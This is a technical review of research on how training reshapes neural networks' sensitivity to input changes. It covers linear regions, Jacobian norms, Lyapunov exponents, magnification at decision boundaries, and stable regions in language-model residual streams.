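For inputs of equal length, the kernel of a wide random fully connected network depends only on the angle between them. Such a network should therefore be equally sensitive at every input of a given length and in every direction perpendicular to the input. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) similarly derive that, at infinite width, the factor by which the network magnifies small volumes around an input depends only on the input's length, not on its class.

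The kernel also rules out a flat response around an input followed by a jump. Suppose we move from input $A$ to input $B$ through inputs of the same length. Let $c_B \ge 0$ be the correlation between $A$ and $B$, and $c$ the correlation between $A$ and a point on the way. The correlation map of the whole network, $F$, is convex, so its graph lies below the straight line from $(c_B, F(c_B))$ to $(1,1)$. Therefore

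$$\frac{1-F(c)}{1-F(c_B)} \ge \frac{1-c}{1-c_B}.$$

Each side is a squared distance from $A$, divided by its value at $B$. At every point, the representation has moved at least as large a fraction of its final distance as the input has. In the 20-layer erf network with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, turning an input by 0.1 radians towards an orthogonal one moves the representation 89% of its final distance. No choice of initial variances produces a plateau around an input in a wide random network, so a plateau is evidence of training.

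### Training from different phases

Trajectory length extends the earlier calculation for a circle of inputs to trained networks. It is the length of a curve of inputs, measured at each layer as the curve passes through the network. In *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained networks on MNIST from two initial weight variances and measured an arc between two images. With an initial $\sigma_w^2$ of 16, training shortened the arc in every layer they plotted except the first, where the arc became longer. With an initial $\sigma_w^2$ of 3, training lengthened the arc. Arcs between random points changed in the same directions, but more slowly.

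Their theorem for random networks covers hard tanh, which is linear between −1 and 1 and constant outside. With this activation and no biases, the two variances give $\chi_1 \approx 3.4$ and $\chi_1 \approx 1.6$. If the trained networks were of this type, both started in the chaotic phase, yet training moved them in opposite directions, so the phase alone doesn't predict whether training will smooth a network.

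Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, compared starting points in all three phases. The exponent they measured is

$$\lambda(x) = \frac1L \ln s_{\max}(x),$$

where $s_{\max}(x)$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian at input $x$. A positive exponent means that the network stretches some small change at that input. They trained tanh networks with eight hidden layers of 50 neurons from weight variances 18% below the critical value, at it, and 22% above it. In all three cases, the distribution of exponents over inputs moved during training until it was centred near zero.

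The data may explain why the starting point mattered so little after training. If inputs from opposite classes lie 0.01 apart and the output must change by about 1 between them, the network must stretch that distance by a factor of about 100, whatever its initial variances. Training can reduce the stretching in a network that starts with too much, but must increase it in one that starts with too little. This would also explain the opposite changes in trajectory length. But not all trained networks end near criticality, since the MNIST networks of Vock and Meisel all became chaotic.

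In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016), a convolutional network that started at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ did not lengthen trajectories exponentially before training on CIFAR-10, but did afterwards. Its weights grew in every layer. Raising the weight variance from 2 to 3 in seven ReLU layers without biases would make every curve about four times longer without changing any angle. For ReLU networks, the lengths alone therefore do not show whether nearby images became less similar relative to unrelated ones.

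Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers shortened trajectories after a few hundred training steps. This does not contradict the earlier result that batch normalisation makes random networks chaotic, because dividing by a standard deviation can shorten a curve without bringing its points closer in angle.

### Near the data and away from it

The Jacobian norm $\|J\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared slopes. If we add Gaussian noise of small variance $\epsilon$ to every input component, the average squared change in the output is about $\epsilon\|J\|^2$. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) computed this norm for the class probabilities. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network of width 200 128 times on MNIST, then measured the norm along ellipses in input space.

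On ellipses through three training images, the norm dropped sharply near each image and was lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. It was roughly constant on random ellipses, which pass nowhere near the data. This pattern fits the idea that training flattens the response within classes, but the softmax could produce much of it. The network is confident at its training images, which lowers the slopes of the probabilities even if the logits are no flatter there.

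A second measurement avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the softmax. Novak and colleagues counted how often neurons switched between the linear pieces of their activation functions along the same ellipses. These transitions also became rarer near training images. In a separate 15-layer network, they mapped the transitions in the last hidden layer before and after training. The training images lay in areas with few transitions only after training.

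Novak and colleagues then compared networks from a sweep of more than 330,000 training runs. Among fully connected networks that fitted their training data, those with a lower Jacobian norm at test inputs had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy on all four image data sets. Random labels and full-batch training raised the norm, while data augmentation lowered it. The norm of the logits' Jacobian predicted test performance less well, so part of the relationship probably reflects the networks' confidence. However, some misclassified images had extremely low norms.

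*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports that sensitivity to random input changes predicts the test loss of both fully connected and convolutional networks, even when measured before training. Dropout and batch normalisation reduced both sensitivity and test loss. If sensitivity before training is informative, the initial kernel should help to choose between architectures, although training changes the sensitivity.

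### Linear regions during training

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a different linear function on each. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that the average number of regions along a line in a random network is proportional to the number of neurons. Specially chosen weights can give exponentially many regions, but in a typical network each neuron adds only a few. The expected density of a neuron's switching points depends on the size of its gradient, which stays moderate at the critical initialisation they used if the layers are wide enough for the depth.

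They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The number of regions along lines through training images fell slightly during the first half epoch and then rose again, but it stayed close to the number of neurons throughout. The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. It was similar for random points, training images and test images, which is evidence against an unusually flat zone around the data.

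*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) made the task harder by corrupting some of the MNIST labels, so that a network with 96 neurons had to memorise them. The number of regions along a line rose only slightly.

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) looked at smaller neighbourhoods and trained for longer. They placed pairs of points around each input, at distance 0.005 along 25 random perpendicular directions, and counted the neurons that were on for some of these points and off for others. A high count means many region boundaries pass close to the input.

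They found that the count usually fell at first, then rose until the network fitted its training data, and much later fell again. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second fall began after about 10,000 steps. Exact plots of the regions in a plane through three training images showed large regions around the images and many small ones along the decision boundary. Hanin and Rolnick also saw the first fall and the rise, but they may not have trained long enough to see the second fall. The two measures also differ, since the distance to the nearest boundary depends on a single neuron.

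The late decline came with better resistance to adversarial examples. A residual network without batch normalisation began to classify attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, its accuracy on them was almost as high as on ordinary test images. If this result holds more widely, a measurement taken when test accuracy levels off would miss much of the flattening.

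Humayun and colleagues also found exceptions. With batch normalisation, the count around the data stayed higher, and the late gain in robustness disappeared or took much longer to appear. In a residual network with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, the count kept rising for as long as they trained it. Memorising random labels delayed the decline. They used the Adam optimiser in all their experiments. They have no theory of why regions move so late.

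Region counts also don't measure how much the slope changes from one region to the next. A boundary where the slope changes by 0.1% counts as much as one where it reverses. The counts are therefore most useful alongside a measure of how much the output changes with the input. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) compares the local density of regions with the total variation of the network's function. It also cites experiments in which networks that lost regions during training became nearly constant on large parts of the input space.

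### Steep ridges at class boundaries

The probabilities of an accurate, confident classifier have to change between classes and stay nearly constant elsewhere, so steep probabilities at a decision boundary are unsurprising. Hidden layers are a better test because they could separate the classes without stretching the boundary.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured the magnification factor $\sqrt{\det(J^\top J)}$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of a hidden representation. This is the factor by which the layer scales the volume of a small region of inputs. They first trained networks with one hidden layer to separate points on either side of a wavy line. The peaks of the magnification factor had no clear relation to the line before training, but lay close to it afterwards.

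They then trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 to 92% test accuracy and measured the factor at blends of two or three images. It was largest near the decision boundaries and smallest inside the class regions, and the contrast grew from the first block of layers to the last. The factor was not large between three correctly classified images of the same class, but it was large at boundaries the network had put in the wrong place, so the stretching follows the network's decisions rather than the true labels.

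The volume contrast can exaggerate how much individual distances change. The last hidden layer of this network had 512 neurons, so raising all 512 singular values of the Jacobian by 1% would multiply the volume by about 160. Blends of photographs don't look like natural images, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is its reliance on such low-dimensional slices.

The same result can appear without labels during training, depending on the method. Networks trained with Barlow Twins, which learns representations from unlabelled images, also magnified the boundaries of a classifier added afterwards. Networks trained with SimCLR, another such method, showed no clear pattern. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that ordinary distances are the wrong measure for SimCLR because it normalises the representations.

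Lyapunov exponents measure stretching in the most sensitive direction rather than the change in volume. Storm and colleagues trained tanh networks to separate two classes of points in a plane, and found that large exponents formed ridges along the decision boundary. In deep networks, the most stretched direction was perpendicular to the ridge. The ridges became sharper with depth, but the total stretching on them levelled off, as we would expect if the distance between opposite classes determines the total.

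The MNIST experiment used a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons. Exponents were small or negative at the centres of the digit clusters and larger between them. Test images with larger exponents had higher error rates, and ten networks trained from different initial weights gave more uncertain predictions for those images. Along an adversarial path from a 9 to a 4, the exponent started small, rose near the decision boundary and fell again on the other side.

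The ridges faded as the layers became wider. Storm and colleagues attribute this to lazy training. In support, they found that training only the output weights on top of two random hidden layers gave lower errors as the width grew, though training all the weights gave even lower errors. However, width alone does not make training lazy. The networks of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues showed a clear peak at the boundary even with 250 hidden neurons, the widest in their comparison.

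*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) again finds ridges at the decision boundaries, this time in networks whose representation evolves continuously instead of layer by layer. On the ridge, small changes grew in every direction in one example, while in another they grew in one direction and shrank in the other. So we can't tell from a steep ridge whether the network is also sensitive to changes along the boundary. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) defines a criterion for this geometry that requires the most stretched input direction to be perpendicular to the decision boundary.

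### Stable regions in language models

A language model has no fixed classes of inputs, but one can still ask whether its output changes gradually or in jumps. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries for each token and to which every layer adds its output. They took the vectors $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced $A$ with a blend of the two and measured

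$$d(\alpha) = \|G(A) - G(A + \alpha(B-A))\|,$$

where $G$ gives the vector after the last layer, before the model turns it into word probabilities. They computed $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ at 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The models were two from the OLMo family and three from the Qwen2 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

In trained models, the output typically stayed almost the same near $A$, changed abruptly somewhere in the middle, and was almost constant again near $B$. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. In randomly initialised OLMo models, the curves were close to straight lines. Stable regions appeared only with training, which agrees with the convexity argument for random fully connected networks, although that argument doesn't cover attention.

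The jumps became steeper during training, and the increase levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one. Larger models also had steeper jumps. A steeper median curve could mean that the boundaries were sharper or that a boundary separated more of the pairs. To distinguish these, Janiak and colleagues plotted the output over planes through the vectors of three prompts. In OLMo-7B, a smooth gradient at initialisation turned into patches with increasingly sharp edges, and a few patches seemed to split during training.

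Stable regions seem to be much larger than linear regions. As the input moved from one prompt to an unrelated one, the output of Qwen2-0.5B usually jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of the gates in its last layer changed sign. Most of these sign changes evidently had little effect on the output, which is the weakness of region counts noted earlier.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning. For three hand-picked pairs of similar prompts, such as a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves in Qwen2-0.5B were nearly straight. They take this as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region. But dividing by $d(1)$ removes the size of the change, so a straight curve means the change is gradual, but it could still be large. In larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar pairs differed less, perhaps because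 these models distinguish even similar prompts precisely.

The effect also depends on the layer and the model. Replacing the vector after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. The models they report testing are all relatively small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

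### Where training makes networks rougher

A function can become flatter at most inputs even as its mean squared slope increases. Suppose the output rises from −1 to 1 along a path of length 1. If it rises evenly, the slope is 2 everywhere and the mean squared slope is 4. If the whole change happens in the middle 5% of the path, the slope is 40 there and zero elsewhere, so the median slope is zero but the mean squared slope is 80. The average slope is 2 in both cases, so a measure like the trajectory length of the output would be the same.

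Sensitivity also depends on the kind of input change. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared random smooth deformations of images with random noise. The deformations moved pixels near the centre by about one pixel, and the noise had the same length as the average change that the deformations caused. The relative stability

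$$R_f = \frac{\text{median of } \|f(\text{deformed image}) - f(\text{image})\|^2}{\text{median of } \|f(\text{noisy image}) - f(\text{image})\|^2}$$

is below 1 if the network $f$ responds less to deformations than to noise. The initial kernel of a wide fully connected network predicts a value close to 1, because it depends on the size of the angle and not on the direction of the change. The measured values were close to 1 at initialisation, for convolutional networks too.

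After training, $R_f$ fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks on four image data sets. In these trained networks, it decreased steadily from layer to layer. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was close to $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, which is 2% for $R_f = 0.01$ and 20% for $R_f = 1$. Training a fully connected network with four hidden layers on the full data set raised $R_f$ above 1, meaning that the network became more sensitive to smooth deformations than to noise. Smooth deformations rarely change what an image shows, so training did not flatten this network's response to them within classes.

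Petrini and colleagues also measured the response to noise alone, divided by the typical difference between the outputs for two test images. In modern networks, this normalized response always increased with the number of training images, and better classifiers were more sensitive to noise. They attribute this increase to the large gradients that a good classifier needs near the decision boundary. The response to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others, so a low $R_f$ does not necessarily mean that the network ignores deformations.

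Novak and colleagues found that less sensitive networks generalised better, which seems to contradict this result. Both correlations can hold because the architectures and measures differ. Novak and colleagues studied fully connected networks, used the slopes of probabilities, and did not divide by the variation of the output between images.

The increase in noise sensitivity is harder to reconcile with a response that is flat within classes and steep at the boundaries between them. Petrini and colleagues report medians, which steep slopes near a boundary affect only if the noise moves many test images into the steep region. Either a large share of images lie that close to a boundary, or the response has also become steeper inside the classes. They compare networks trained on different amounts of data, so their results don't show how much either effect has grown since initialisation. Running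 the protocol separately on test images at different distances from the nearest decision boundary would distinguish the two explanations.
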